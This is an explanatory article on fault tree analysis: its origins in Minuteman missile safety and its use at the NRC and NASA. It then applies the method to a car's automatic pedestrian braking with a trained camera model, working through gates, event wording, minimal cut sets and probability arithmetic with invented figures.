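# Fault Tree Analysis for Safety-Critical AI Systems

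## What a fault tree is and where the method began

Fault tree analysis is a method for working out how a system could produce a particular accident and how likely that is. The analyst names the accident, reasons backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it, and draws the result as a branching diagram called a fault tree. If the probabilities of the causes at the ends of the branches are known, the analyst can use them to calculate the probability of the accident. Engineers have used the method on missiles, aircraft, nuclear power stations and chemical plants. Engineers who now put trained models into cars and other dangerous machines have to decide how much of the method still applies.

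Bell Telephone Laboratories, where the method began, explained it with a domestic hot-water tank, in a 1962 report that Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* reprints in part. A gas burner heats the water. When the water is hot enough, a temperature sensor signals a controller, and the controller shuts the gas valve. A relief valve on the tank opens if the pressure climbs too high. The accident is a burst tank. For that to happen the relief valve must fail to open and the burner must also keep running. The burner keeps running if the sensor fails to signal, or if the controller fails to act on the gas valve, or if the gas valve fails to close. Write F for the burst tank, A for the relief valve and B, C and D for the three heating faults, and the whole tree fits on one line:

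F = A · (B + C + D)

The dot means "and" and the plus sign means "or". In a drawn tree a symbol called a gate takes the place of each.

Even without probabilities, the tree shows that no single failure bursts the tank and that every combination of failures that bursts it includes a stuck relief valve. (Engineers call such a combination a minimal cut set if none of its failures can be left out.) Now suppose, with invented figures, that each heating fault has a 1% chance of occurring in a year and that the relief valve sticks one time in a thousand. The burner then runs on in about 3% of years, and the tank bursts with a probability of about 0.03 × 0.001, or three in 100,000 a year. Making the valve half as likely to stick would halve that figure, while a sensor that never failed would reduce it by only a third. People want this kind of answer from a fault tree because it helps them decide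 where to spend money.

Bell's engineers noted that the small tree assumes the rest of the plumbing works normally, because a hot tap stuck open would release the pressure and prevent the accident. They also noted that the order of events matters. If the burner keeps running while the relief valve still works, water floods the basement, and somebody presumably turns off the gas.

### The terms

The burst tank is the top event, the one unwanted event at the root of the tree. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) stresses that a fault tree covers only the causes of its top event that the analyst judges realistic, not everything that can go wrong. Scalding water at the tap would need a separate tree.

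The basic events come from the sensor, controller, gas valve and relief valve. They are the root causes at which the analyst stops and assigns probabilities. The analyst chooses how far down to go. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) illustrates this choice with a telephone, which could be analysed down to its screws or its molecules. It advises analysts who want to calculate a failure probability to stop at components for which they can get failure data.

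Fault tree analysis distinguishes failures from faults. A relay that stays open when it receives a voltage has failed. If an upstream part sends the voltage at the wrong moment, the relay closes as designed, but the circuit still ends up in a bad state. Stamatelatos and colleagues call this a fault of the relay, not a failure. They say the same of a drawbridge that lifts without warning because its attendant gave the command at the wrong time. In this usage, every failure is a fault, but many faults occur in parts that have not failed. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as overheated water under rising pressure. For a nuclear missile system, Boeing defined it by the danger to life, health, property and "the international relations of the United States".

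Probabilities of failure come in two main forms, and confusing them can ruin a calculation. For a part that stands idle until it is needed, like the relief valve, the natural figure is a failure probability per demand, the chance that it fails when needed. For a part that runs all the time, the natural figure is a rate per hour, usually written λ. The chance of at least one failure in t hours is then 1 − e^(−λt), which is very nearly λt when λt is below about 0.1. Bell's report gives the example of a circuit with a rate of 250 failures per billion hours. Over 30,000 hours its probability of failure is 0.0075, so about 75 of 10,000 such circuits would fail. The formula assumes a constant rate, with no early failures from bad manufacture and no later failures from wear.

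A table of Space Shuttle data in the NASA handbook shows how much the unit matters. It lists the figure 0.0000255 for more than one kind of failure of the same burst disk (a seal meant to give way under pressure). The table counts the figure once for a failure to burst, but treats it as an hourly rate for an external leak, which comes to about 0.0055 over 217.5 hours.

Two events are statistically independent if the occurrence of one does not change the probability of the other. Multiplying 0.03 by 0.001 above assumed independence. If hard water deposits scale on both the sensor and the relief valve, their failures are no longer independent, and the true risk is higher than the product, perhaps much higher. Shared causes like this also weaken redundancy, which means having extra ways to do a job so that one failure does not cause the top event. The relief valve is a kind of redundancy because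 it protects the tank when the temperature control fails, but it adds less protection if the same cause can disable both.

A learned component is a system part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by hand. One example is a neural network that picks out pedestrians in camera images.

### Reasoning backwards and reasoning forwards

A fault tree works backwards from an effect to its causes. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst works forwards, listing the ways each component can fail and what each failure would do to the system. For the tank, an FMEA would show that if the gas valve sticks open, the relief valve lifts and the basement floods, and that if the relief valve sticks shut, there is no immediate effect. It would not show the tank bursting, because that takes both failures and an ordinary FMEA considers failures one at a time.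 An event tree also works forwards, but it starts from a single initiating event and branches at each safeguard according to whether the safeguard works. Here it would start with a burner that runs on and branch at the relief valve, leading to a flooded basement if the valve works and a burst tank if it doesn't. An event tree is therefore better for seeing the range of outcomes from one mishap, while a fault tree is better when the analyst already knows which outcome to worry about.

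How much FMEA misses depends on the system. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe two amplifiers in parallel, each with a failure probability of one in a thousand. In nine failures out of ten, the amplifier simply stops working, and the system can run on the other one. The remaining failures are short circuits, which bring the system down, or failures that a cautious analyst assumes would do the same. The FMEA therefore gives a probability of two in 10,000 that a single failure brings down the system. It ignores the case in which both amplifiers stop working together, but if they fail independently, the probability of that is less than one in a million, so the omission hardly matters. The hot-water tank accident, however, requires a combination of failures, so FMEA misses it entirely.

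Large studies use both directions. A probabilistic risk assessment is a full numerical study of what can go wrong in a plant or vehicle. In it, event trees set out the accident sequences, and fault trees supply probabilities for system failures that lack direct data. According to the NASA handbook, such a study of the Space Shuttle can involve tens of thousands of sequences and hundreds of fault trees.

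### From missile silos to reactors and spacecraft

The first important top event was the accidental launch of a nuclear missile. The US Air Force wanted to know how well the launch control system of its Minuteman missile guarded against this, and H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories, working with A. Mearns, devised the fault tree to find out. Ericson's (2000) teaching slides, *Fault Tree Analysis*, date the work to "circa 1961", while other accounts give 1962, and the Bell report is dated 15 September 1962. Both years may be right if the idea came a year or so before the report. Boeing credits Bell Laboratories but does not mention Watson, whose name comes from later accounts.

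The parts of the Bell report that Boeing reprinted show that a fault tree could already reveal a design weakness without any arithmetic, which is what its users still want from it. One branch of the Minuteman tree covered the launch enable system, which the Air Force had added partly to protect against accidental launch. Its designers also had to make sure that an enemy could not disable the missiles by damaging the system, so they built it to go to the armed state when something broke. The tree showed this weakness as a large number of "or" gates, because any one of many different malfunctions would arm the safety switch.

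Much of the later argument over the method already appears in what the Bell engineers wrote about its arithmetic. They warned that people tend to put faith in definite numbers, "forgetting their shaky foundations", and said that their own figures were "not sacred". They did claim that the figures showed which areas of the design were critical.

Boeing adopted the method and extended it to the whole weapon system. Its plan for the WS-133B version of Minuteman called for the probabilities of an inadvertent launch and a faulty launch (an authorised launch whose warhead lands outside the specified area), a list of the failures that contributed too much to either, and recommended changes. Seven contractors, including Boeing, each had to draw trees for their own equipment, and one of them had to combine the trees. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that three trees were enough to cover Minuteman.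 Ericson credits David Haasl of Boeing with recognising in 1963 how the technique could be used in safety work. The first papers on it appeared at a conference in Seattle in June 1965, and Boeing began to apply it to commercial aircraft at about the same time.

Nuclear regulators took up the method next. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study, which combined event trees and fault trees to estimate the risk of accidents at commercial reactors. A group that reviewed the study advised that the commission could and should use these methods more widely. Vesely and colleagues cite that advice as a reason for their 1981 handbook, which grew out of a course the commission had run since 1975 for more than 200 of its staff and contractors. Haasl, who had left Boeing by then, taught the course and was one of the handbook's four authors. According to NASA,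 the nuclear industry itself adopted probabilistic risk assessment only after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station.

Early in the Apollo programme, someone at NASA asked for the probability of sending astronauts to the Moon and bringing them back alive. The answer was unacceptably low. Stamatelatos and colleagues, who describe the effort only as a calculation "of some sort", write that the result put NASA off numerical risk estimates for some two decades. The agency relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until 1986, when the shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. NASA then returned to fault trees, and in 2002 it issued the aerospace handbook, with William Vesely of the 1981 volume as lead author. This history does not prove that a fault tree would have saved Challenger, but NASA had a poor reason for dropping the method, which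 was that it disliked the result. Such a crude calculation would not have justified cancelling the Moon landing either. NASA would have done better to follow the Bell engineers' advice and use the figures to find weak points, while otherwise distrusting them.

### What changes with a trained model

Most of the basic events in these early trees were broken parts. In its ground rules, Boeing told analysts to assume that failures occur at random, which is a fair approximation for relays and amplifiers. But a learned component can produce a wrong output even when every part works as built. For example, a network that detects pedestrians might miss a man half hidden by a parked van, even though the camera works, the processor carries out every instruction correctly, and the network computes exactly what its training fixed it to compute.

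By the test of the relay and the drawbridge, a network that misses a pedestrian has not failed. The miss is also awkward to treat as a fault. The analyst can trace the drawbridge fault to an attendant's bad command, but the network received a perfectly good image, so there is no comparable error to trace. The NASA handbook's glossary defines failure more broadly than its chapter on the subject and includes "an incorrect output". An analyst who adopts that definition can enter "network misses pedestrian" as a basic event and continue with the tree.

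Ordinary software raised part of this difficulty long ago, and the NASA handbook lists software errors among the events that a tree may contain. But a programmer can usually trace such an error to a line of code that departs from the specification, and correct it. In a trained network, the behaviour is spread over millions of numerical values, and no specification states which patterns of pixels make a pedestrian. A relay that has worked all year may also fail tomorrow under identical conditions, whereas a network given the same image again will usually miss the same pedestrian, so its failure rate depends on which scenes the car meets. The probability assigned to that basic event therefore depends partly on streets, weather and parked vans, and cannot be found in a table of part failure rates like those the Minuteman contractors had.

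## Drawing the tree: top event, AND and OR gates, and root causes

An analyst drawing the tree has to decide what counts as a network missing a pedestrian, and how a miss could lead to an accident, before anyone can estimate how often misses happen. For example, a car might have automatic pedestrian braking and a human driver. A camera films the road, a trained model identifies pedestrians in the images, and a controller sends a braking command when the model detects one in the car's path. The driver can also press the pedal, which operates the same brakes.

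Stamatelatos and colleagues divide a fault tree analysis into eight steps, and drawing the tree is the sixth. The analyst first settles the objective, the top event, the scope, the level of detail and the ground rules, such as how to name events. After drawing the tree, the analyst evaluates it and interprets the results. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that analysts get the top event wrong surprisingly often, because they never check it with the people who commissioned the study.

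### Stating the accident and the boundary

The top event can be called "The car does not brake for a pedestrian in its path", but this name doesn't specify how soon or how hard the car has to brake. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise analysts to write down the conditions for success first, then define failure as not meeting them. If a cooling system needs two of its three pumps to start and run for 12 hours, it fails when two pumps stop early or never start. For the car, success could mean braking hard enough to stop before reaching any pedestrian who is in its path and farther away than its stopping distance on a dry road. The top event is a failure to do so on one such occasion. This definition excludes a child who steps out two metres in front of a car at 50 km/h, because no brakes could stop the car in time. That accident needs a separate tree that includes speed as a cause.

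Vesely and colleagues warn that a top event that is too general makes the analysis unmanageable, and one that is too specific gives too narrow a view. For example, "the car injures somebody" is too general because the analysis would have to include the doors and airbags, while "the car does not brake for a pedestrian in a red coat" is too specific because it would exclude nearly all pedestrians.

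The analyst also has to decide where the system ends. Vesely and colleagues give the example of a television owner with poor reception, who would do better to study the angle of the roof antenna than the ionosphere. The analyst must still assume a state for everything left outside the system. In the braking example, the assumptions are that the automatic system is on, the electrical supply works and the camera lens is clean. Stamatelatos and colleagues want such assumptions written on the drawing, where a later analyst can replace one of them with a branch. They also want the scope to name the version of the design. The version matters more for a trained model than for a valve, because the maker can retrain the model and send it to every car overnight, after which the old tree no longer describes the current system.

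### One step at a time

The central rule for building the tree is to identify the immediate, necessary and sufficient causes of each event. Immediate causes are the nearest ones in the chain. They are necessary and sufficient if the event always follows from them, joined by the right gate, and never occurs without them. If no water comes out of a tap, the immediate cause is either a blockage in the tap or a lack of water reaching it. A burst main down the street is a more distant cause.

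Both handbooks call this the "Think Small" rule and show what an analyst would miss by taking a larger step. Suppose a relay station should pass on a signal, but no signal arrives at the far end. An analyst who immediately writes "the station received no input" misses the case in which the station received its input but sent nothing out. The smaller step produces two cases, input without output and no input, which together cover everything that could have happened inside the station, including things nobody has thought of.

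In the car example, either the controller or the driver can stop the car, so the top event needs an AND gate: neither automatic braking nor the driver's braking slows the car enough. Automatic braking does not slow the car if the brakes receive a command and do not work, or if they receive no command. They receive no command if the controller gets a report of a pedestrian and sends nothing, or if it gets no report. If the lens is clean and the supply is working, the controller gets no report only if the camera model has missed the pedestrian. The driver's braking does not slow the car if the brakes do not work or the driver does not use them.

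```
Car does not brake for a pedestrian in its path      [AND]
|
|-- Automatic braking does not slow the car enough   [OR]
|     |-- C  the camera model misses the pedestrian
|     |-- K  the controller sends no command
|     |-- B  the brakes fail
|
|-- The driver's braking does not slow it enough     [OR]
      |-- D  the driver does not brake
      |-- B  the brakes fail
```

In the notation used for the hot-water tank, the tree is (C + K + B) · (D + B). The drawing leaves out two events from the reasoning, "the brakes receive no command" and "the controller gets no report". Vesely and colleagues tolerate this shortening in a summary made for calculation, but forbid it while the analyst is still building the tree, because a gate without a worded event above it may mean that the analyst does not fully understand the system. They also ask the analyst to list every input to a gate before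 exploring any of them. An analyst who spent a week on the camera before listing the other inputs could easily forget the brakes.

Brake failure appears in both branches under the same name, B. Stamatelatos and colleagues point out that if one physical failure has two names under an AND gate, the calculation will count it as two failures. Here B satisfies both sides of the gate, so failed brakes cause the accident by themselves, however reliable the camera model is. A broken pedal would disable only the driver's side and would need its own event, which this small example omits.

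Under the "No Miracles" rule, if a component would pass a fault on by working normally, the analyst must assume that it works normally. For example, a controller that receives no report of a pedestrian normally sends no brake command, so the analyst cannot assume that a glitch will make it brake at the right moment.

### The gates

The output of an OR gate occurs if at least one of its inputs occurs, and the output of an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. Vesely and colleagues add that the inputs to an AND gate jointly cause its output, while the inputs to an OR gate are more specific descriptions of the output itself. For example, "valve closed by hardware failure" and "valve closed by human error" are two ways for a valve to be closed. If an input to an OR gate seems to cause the output only in combination with something else, an AND gate is missing.

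Darkness contributes to a failure of automatic braking only if the model also misses the pedestrian in the dark. Adding "it is dark" to the OR gate above C would be wrong, because the tree would then mean that braking fails on every night drive. The inhibit gate, a special case of the AND gate, fits such cases. It has one input and a condition, which the analyst writes in an ellipse at the side, and the input produces the output only if the condition holds. The 1981 example was a fuel line that freezes only below the freezing point of gasoline. Stamatelatos and colleagues use an O-ring that loses its flexibility below a critical temperature, which is how a seal on Challenger's booster failed.

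Another version of the inhibit gate suits trained models better. Its input is a circumstance that is necessary for the output but does not always lead to it, and the ellipse shows how often the output follows. For the car, the input is "the pedestrian is in the dark" and the ellipse shows the fraction of such pedestrians that the model misses. Daylight has its own gate with a different fraction, and an OR gate combines the outputs of the two gates.

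A k-of-n gate, which Stamatelatos and colleagues call a combination gate, has an output that occurs if at least k of its n inputs occur. They show a system that goes down when two of its three parallel sets of equipment fail. Drawn with ordinary gates, this takes three AND gates under an OR gate, with each set appearing twice. The combination gate replaces all of that with a hexagon containing the number 2. It is easy to put the wrong number in the hexagon, because engineers usually specify how many parts must work, while the gate counts failures. A system that needs m of its n parts fails once n − m + 1 of them have failed. If a car has four cameras and brakes when at least three report a pedestrian, two misses are enough to defeat it, so the right gate is 2-of-4. The OR gate is the case k = 1 and the AND gate the case k = n. (Other gates deal with events whose order matters.)

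A circle marks a basic event, which needs no further breakdown. A diamond marks an undeveloped event, which the analyst does not pursue, either because it matters too little or because information is missing. The analyst should note beside each diamond which reason applies, because a diamond over an unstudied model may hide the largest risk in the tree.

### Sorting the faults

For every event, the analyst asks whether the failure of one component could account for it. If so, the handbooks prescribe an OR gate and a search for three kinds of cause. In a primary fault, the component fails under conditions it was qualified for, like a tank that bursts below its rated pressure because of a bad weld. In a secondary fault, it fails under harsher conditions, like a tank that bursts above that pressure. In a command fault, the component works properly but receives a wrong signal or none, as in the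 relay and drawbridge examples. If no single component could account for the event, as with the top event of the braking tree, the analyst identifies the event's immediate causes and chooses the gate that fits them.

The camera model can have each of these kinds of fault. If it misses a pedestrian in ordinary daylight, that is a primary fault. If it misses one in a blizzard, and its stated operating conditions exclude snow, that is a secondary fault. If mud covers the lens, the model receives an image with no pedestrian in it and correctly reports none, which is a command fault. The model's operating conditions are harder to specify than a tank's single rated pressure, because they cover many combinations of weather, light, roads and clothing. Unless somebody has written them down carefully, the analyst cannot tell a primary fault from a secondary one.

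Stamatelatos and colleagues' ground rules exclude conditions outside the design from the tree unless there is a special reason to include them. That makes sense for a valve whose surroundings engineers control, but it would be a bad default for a car, which may encounter snow even if its specification doesn't mention it. If the car is supposed to detect snow and return control to the driver, the tree should include a failure to do so. Otherwise, it should include the snow itself as a condition.

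### Wording an event for a learned component

Vesely and colleagues tell analysts to state what the fault is and when it occurs, and to enlarge the box if the words do not fit. "Motor fails to start when power is applied" meets this standard. "Camera AI fails" is too vague, because it could mean that the processor crashed, that the AI missed a pedestrian, or that it detected one who was not there. The four events of the braking tree could be worded as follows.

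| Event | Full wording |
|---|---|
| C | With a clean lens and a pedestrian in the car's path, the camera model does not report the pedestrian in time for the car to stop |
| K | The controller sends no braking command in time, although the model reports the pedestrian |
| D | The driver does not brake hard enough in time, on an occasion when the automatic system has not braked |
| B | The brakes do not slow the car enough, whether the controller or the driver applies them |

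C describes a wrong output without naming a broken part. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) does the same in a fault tree for an emergency-braking system, where the basic event for the learned component represents insufficient performance and a separate event covers other random hardware failures. The tree leaves out logic errors in conventional software, as recommended practice in its field allows. An analyst who made the same choice would count only hardware failures under K and should note this beside the event, because a programming mistake in the controller also leaves the car without a command.

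Because C includes the words "in time", it has to refer to a whole encounter with a pedestrian. A camera delivers many images a second, and a miss in one of them is harmless if the model finds the pedestrian in the next. An error rate per image therefore measures a different event.

A wrong output is also harder to notice than a failed part. In *Risk and Planning for Mistakes II*, slides for a Carnegie Mellon University course, Kang describes a vehicle that switches to a cruder detector and keeps a greater distance when its lidar (a laser range sensor) fails. Kang then asks about other errors, such as a misclassification. The vehicle can switch only if it detects the lidar failure, and a confident report of an empty road looks the same whether or not the road is empty. "The model gives no output" and "the model gives a wrong output" should therefore be separate events if the design treats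 them differently.

Misses and false alarms also usually belong in separate trees. A miss can lead the car to hit a pedestrian, while a false alarm can make it brake hard when the road ahead is clear and a lorry is close behind. Stamatelatos and colleagues compare two trees for a pipe with two valves in a row. The tree for water failing to flow has OR gates, because either valve alone can block it. The tree for water flowing when it should not has AND gates, because both valves have to let it through. Suppose the car's maker adds a radar and lets the car brake only if the camera and radar agree. Braking for nobody then takes two false alarms, but failing to brake for a pedestrian takes only one miss. The change makes a rear-end collision less likely and hitting a pedestrian more likely, which an analyst could not see after combining both errors as "detection error".

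The word "failure" can mislead a mixed team. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) uses the definitions from a software engineering standard. Under these definitions, a person's error appears as a fault in the software, which can then cause a failure, where the system cannot do its job within specified limits. In fault tree analysis, "fault" is the broader term and includes every failure. The paper notes that the terms vary between standards. A full sentence such as "the model does not report the pedestrian" avoids the problem.

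Car makers also have terms for accidents in which nothing breaks. ISO 21448, published in 2022, defines the safety of the intended functionality as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) explains that these insufficiencies can lie in the specification or in the performance, and that they lead to hazardous behaviour when activated by particular conditions in a scenario, called triggering conditions. An analyst can draw a performance insufficiency and its triggering condition as an inhibit gate. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies the standard to a program that plans a car's path, and describes how a supplier can document a component's triggering conditions and the assumptions about its use. For example, if the supplier of a camera model records that low sun causes misses,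 the car maker can draw an inhibit gate with low sun as the condition.

### Where to stop

Stamatelatos and colleagues say analysts put too much detail in a fault tree more often than too little. They would treat a valve as one component, although it has over a hundred parts, and add detail only where a decision depends on it or where two branches may share something, such as a power supply.

In most cases, the tree should stop at C rather than continue to an OR gate with the causes of C beneath it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists many candidate causes, among them wrong labels in the training data, a shift between the training data and the data in use, shortcut learning (in which a model relies on an incidental feature of its examples) and weak control over changes. A tester can count missed pedestrians, but hardly anyone could say what share of the misses came from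 wrong labels, and several of these causes may contribute to a single miss. The list is more useful to the people who have to improve the model. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter from Carnegie Mellon, treats a learned model as an unreliable component that may go wrong for unknown reasons at unknown times, which amounts to stopping at C.

A similar question is which driver errors to include. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend including errors of omission, such as not responding to an alarm, and leaving out errors of commission, which are unforeseen actions, because there are almost unlimited possibilities. The wording of D makes this distinction largely unnecessary, because a driver who stamps on the accelerator by mistake has also not braked.

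### Trees in teaching and in catalogues

Fault trees for systems with learned components are still fairly new. In *Fault Tree Analysis and Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, Martinez, Eguia and colleagues (2023) reviewed 24 primary sources, from many safety-critical fields, on the use of fault trees and a form of FMEA for systems with AI components. They concluded that the proposed approaches needed more evidence from evaluations.

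The Carnegie Mellon course teaches the method with a lane-keeping assistant. In *Requirements and Risks II*, Kang starts with the requirement that the vehicle must not veer out of its lane. He then lists the machine's specifications, such as the lane detector identifying the markings accurately, and assumptions about the environment, such as the driver responding to a warning. The top event is a violation of the requirement, and the events below it come from violations of a specification or an assumption. Students then look for a design change, such as adding an infrared sensor alongside the first sensor so that both have to fail. Instead of working with probabilities, they consider why these are especially hard to obtain for software. The method is less strict than the handbooks about taking small steps, but its explicit list of assumptions about the environment is an improvement, since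 learned components depend so heavily on the conditions they encounter.

CSIRO's *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)*, an entry in a catalogue of practices from Australia's national science agency, extends the method to what it calls "ethical failures" of AI systems. It lists two drawbacks: trees grow unwieldy for large systems, and they can hardly represent time. Defining the top event may be a greater difficulty. No analyst could find necessary and sufficient causes for "The system treats applicants unfairly", because it does not specify what happens or when. "The model rejects an applicant whom it would have accepted under a different name" would be specific enough to analyze.

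### A wrong requirement and a missing cause

A tree built with Kang's recipe can miss an accident in which every part does its job. Suppose the specification tells the camera model to report people who are standing or walking, and a man has fallen over in the road. The model follows its specification and does not report him. No assumption has been violated either, so a tree built only from violations has no branch for this accident. The earlier wording of C covers it because it refers to a pedestrian in the path of the car, not to the model's specification. Wherever possible, events for learned components should be defined by real-world conditions.

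Fault tree analysis cannot discover a mistake in the requirement behind the top event, because the analyst takes the top event as given. A lane assistant that keeps the car in its lane when a fallen tree blocks the lane has met its requirement, and the top event "the vehicle leaves its lane" has not occurred. In the terms of *STEAM & MoSAFE*, this is a vehicle-level insufficiency of specification. Forward reasoning can discover it if somebody asks what the assistant will do when the lane is blocked.

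The other hard case is a cause that nobody thought of. If the team forgot about ice, the model may report the pedestrian and the controller may command full braking, but the car still slides. B covers this as worded above, but it would not if the analyst had written "a part of the brakes breaks". Wording an event by its effect therefore lets it cover causes that the analyst never considered. However, the probability of B will still leave out ice if the analyst takes it from repair records of worn pads and leaking hoses.

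Some forgotten causes also change the shape of the tree. Suppose the controller treats any touch on the pedal as the driver taking over, and cancels its own braking. A startled driver who presses too lightly then causes both K and D. The tree shows these as separate events that have to coincide, but one light press is enough. Stamatelatos and colleagues require analysts to draw any human error that can disable several components as its own event, with the same name wherever it appears, as with B here, but analysts can do this only if they already know about the interaction.

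Kang tells students that a complete tree is generally impossible because of "unknown unknowns", and recommends talking to people who know the field and adding to the tree as one learns. An analyst could also add a diamond labelled "other causes", but would have to invent its probability. It is better to go through records of past failures and check whether each one is in the tree, as Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend. For the car, these records include reports of crashes and near misses, including those of other makers. Every cause that the analyst leaves out makes the calculated probability too low. Stamatelatos and colleagues therefore regard a result of one in a billion or less as fictitious, and usually as a sign that the analyst has missed the more likely ways for the accident to happen.

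## From the drawing to a probability: minimal cut sets

Brake failure, B, appears in both branches of the braking tree, so working up the drawing gate by gate to calculate the accident's probability gives the wrong answer, in this case about half the true one. To avoid this, analysts first use algebra to turn the tree into a list of its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the accident. They then put in the probabilities.

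### The tree as a set of equations

Vesely and colleagues treat a fault tree as a picture of a set of Boolean equations, one for each gate. Each letter stands for an event that either occurs or does not. Let T be the top event, E1 the failure of automatic braking to slow the car enough, and E2 the same failure on the driver's side. The braking tree then becomes:

```
T  = E1 · E2
E1 = C + K + B
E2 = D + B
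```

Three rules are enough to simplify the expression. The distributive law works as in ordinary algebra: X · (Y + Z) = X · Y + X · Z. Under the idempotent law, X · X = X, because "the brakes fail and the brakes fail" means only that the brakes fail. Under the law of absorption, X + X · Y = X, because if failed brakes cause the accident on their own, the case of failed brakes plus a missed pedestrian adds nothing. The last two laws do not hold for probabilities (0.1 × 0.1 is not 0.1), so the analyst has to finish simplifying before replacing the letters with probabilities.

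### Top-down substitution

The analyst starts from T and keeps replacing gates with their inputs until only basic events remain, while keeping a list of combinations that would each cause the accident. Replacing an AND gate adds all its inputs to the same combination, while replacing an OR gate splits the combination into several, one for each input. *Fault Tree Analysis* (Ruijters and Stoelinga, 2015) lists this top-down method with MOCUS, an early computer program that carried it out.

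```
Start           T
Replace T       E1,E2
Replace E1      C,E2    K,E2    B,E2
Replace E2      C,D    C,B    K,D    K,B    B,D    B,B
Merge repeats   C,D    C,B    K,D    K,B    B,D    B
Absorb          C,D    K,D    B
```

The last step removes {C, B}, {K, B} and {B, D} because each contains B, which is enough by itself to cause the failure. The minimal cut sets are {B}, {C, D} and {K, D}. The car fails to brake for the pedestrian if the brakes fail, if the camera model misses the pedestrian and the driver does not brake, or if the controller sends no command and the driver does not brake. B is a single point of failure, and both other cut sets require that the driver does not brake.

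A top event has only one list of minimal cut sets, even though an analyst can draw many equivalent trees for it. Two analysts whose drawings look different can therefore compare their lists to find out whether they disagree. The list for the braking example also leads to a simpler tree:

T = B + D · (C + K)

Here brake failure sits directly under the top gate, and every basic event appears once. An analyst probably wouldn't draw this version first, because working through one cause at a time leads to the brakes separately on each side.

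The same algebra also gives the minimal path sets, which are the smallest groups of basic events whose absence prevents the accident. To find them, the analyst swaps AND with OR, replaces each failure with its absence, and takes the minimal cut sets of the new tree. The braking tree has two minimal path sets, {B, D} and {B, C, K}. The car stops if the brakes work and the driver uses them, or if the brakes, camera model and controller all work.

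A bottom-up version of the method begins with the lowest gates and substitutes upwards. It usually takes more work, but it also gives the minimal cut sets of every intermediate event, which helps for analysing the automatic system alone. Vesely and colleagues apply both versions to a reactor's water supply with one valve and two pumps. They concede that in such a simple case an engineer could learn as much from the plumbing diagram. The braking example is hardly more complicated. The method becomes valuable when a tree has hundreds of events and some recur in distant branches.

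### Formulas for the gates

Suppose the basic events have the following probabilities per encounter with a pedestrian. The values are invented, and round enough that the arithmetic can be checked by hand.

| Event | Probability per encounter |
|---|---|
| C, the camera model misses the pedestrian | 0.01 |
| K, the controller sends no command | 0.0001 |
| D, the driver does not brake | 0.01 |
| B, the brakes fail | 0.0001 |

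If the inputs of a gate are independent and have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the output of an AND gate has the probability p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. For an OR gate it is easier to calculate the chance that nothing happens and subtract it from one, which gives 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ). If the n inputs of a k-of-n gate all have the same probability p, the output probability is the sum, for every i from k to n, of

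(number of ways to choose i inputs from n) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

For a 2-of-3 gate this comes to 3p²(1 − p) + p³. The four cameras described earlier need a 2-of-4 gate, because the system can fail if any two of them miss a pedestrian. If each camera misses one pedestrian in a hundred and the misses are independent, the gate's probability is about 0.00059.

Inputs with different probabilities need a recursive formula. The analyst takes the first input and considers both possibilities. If it occurs, at least k − 1 of the others must also occur. If it does not, at least k of the others must:

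P(k of n) = p₁ × P(k − 1 of the rest) + (1 − p₁) × P(k of the rest)

The recursion ends when k equals the number of inputs left, which makes an AND gate, or when k reaches zero, where the probability is 1 because at least zero events always occur. For k = 0, Ruijters and Stoelinga instead print the probability that none of the remaining inputs occurs, which makes the formula give the probability of exactly k failures rather than at least k. For a 2-of-3 gate whose inputs each have a probability of 0.1, it would give 0.027 instead of the correct 0.028, which they use elsewhere in the survey.

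### Counting the brakes twice

Applying these formulas to the original drawing gives 0.010198 for E1 and 0.010099 for E2. The AND gate at the top multiplies them to give 0.000103, or about 1.03 accidents in 10,000 encounters. That is too low, because the brakes alone fail in 1 encounter out of 10,000, and a missed pedestrian combined with an inattentive driver should also occur about once in 10,000.

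The product is wrong because it contains the term B × B. In Boolean algebra, B · B is B, which has a probability of 0.0001. Multiplying the two branches as if they were independent gives this term a probability of 0.00000001, the probability that two separate sets of brakes both fail, but this car has only one set. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the extreme case of an AND gate whose two inputs are the same event, with a probability of 0.1. The gate's probability is also 0.1, but multiplication gives 0.01.

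The error grows with the probability of the shared event. If the brakes failed in one encounter out of 1,000, gate-by-gate multiplication would give about 1.2 in 10,000, while the true figure would be 11 in 10,000. Under an OR gate, the calculation overestimates the probability instead, because it counts a repeated event twice. In a large tree, the same power supply may appear under dozens of gates of both kinds, so an analyst can't assume that the result is too high or too low. Gate-by-gate calculation is safe only if every basic event appears once, as in the simplified tree B + D · (C + K).

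### Adding up the cut sets

The probability of a cut set is the product of the probabilities of its events, again if they are independent. That gives 0.0001 for {B}, 0.0001 for {C, D} and 0.000001 for {K, D}. D is defined only for occasions when the automatic system has not braked, so its value of 0.01 has to describe drivers on those occasions, not drivers in general. If drivers tend to miss the same pedestrians as the camera model, the right value could be much higher.

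The probabilities of the three cut sets add up to 0.000201, or 2.01 in 10,000. This rare-event sum is slightly too high because it counts twice any encounter in which two cut sets occur together. The inclusion-exclusion formula corrects this by adding the probabilities of the single cut sets, subtracting those of every pair occurring together, adding those of every three, and so on. For {C, D} and {K, D} together, the events are C, K and D, with D counted once, so the probability is 0.01 × 0.0001 × 0.01. The probabilities of the three pairs add up to 0.0000000201, that of the triple is far smaller, and the exact result is 0.00020098.

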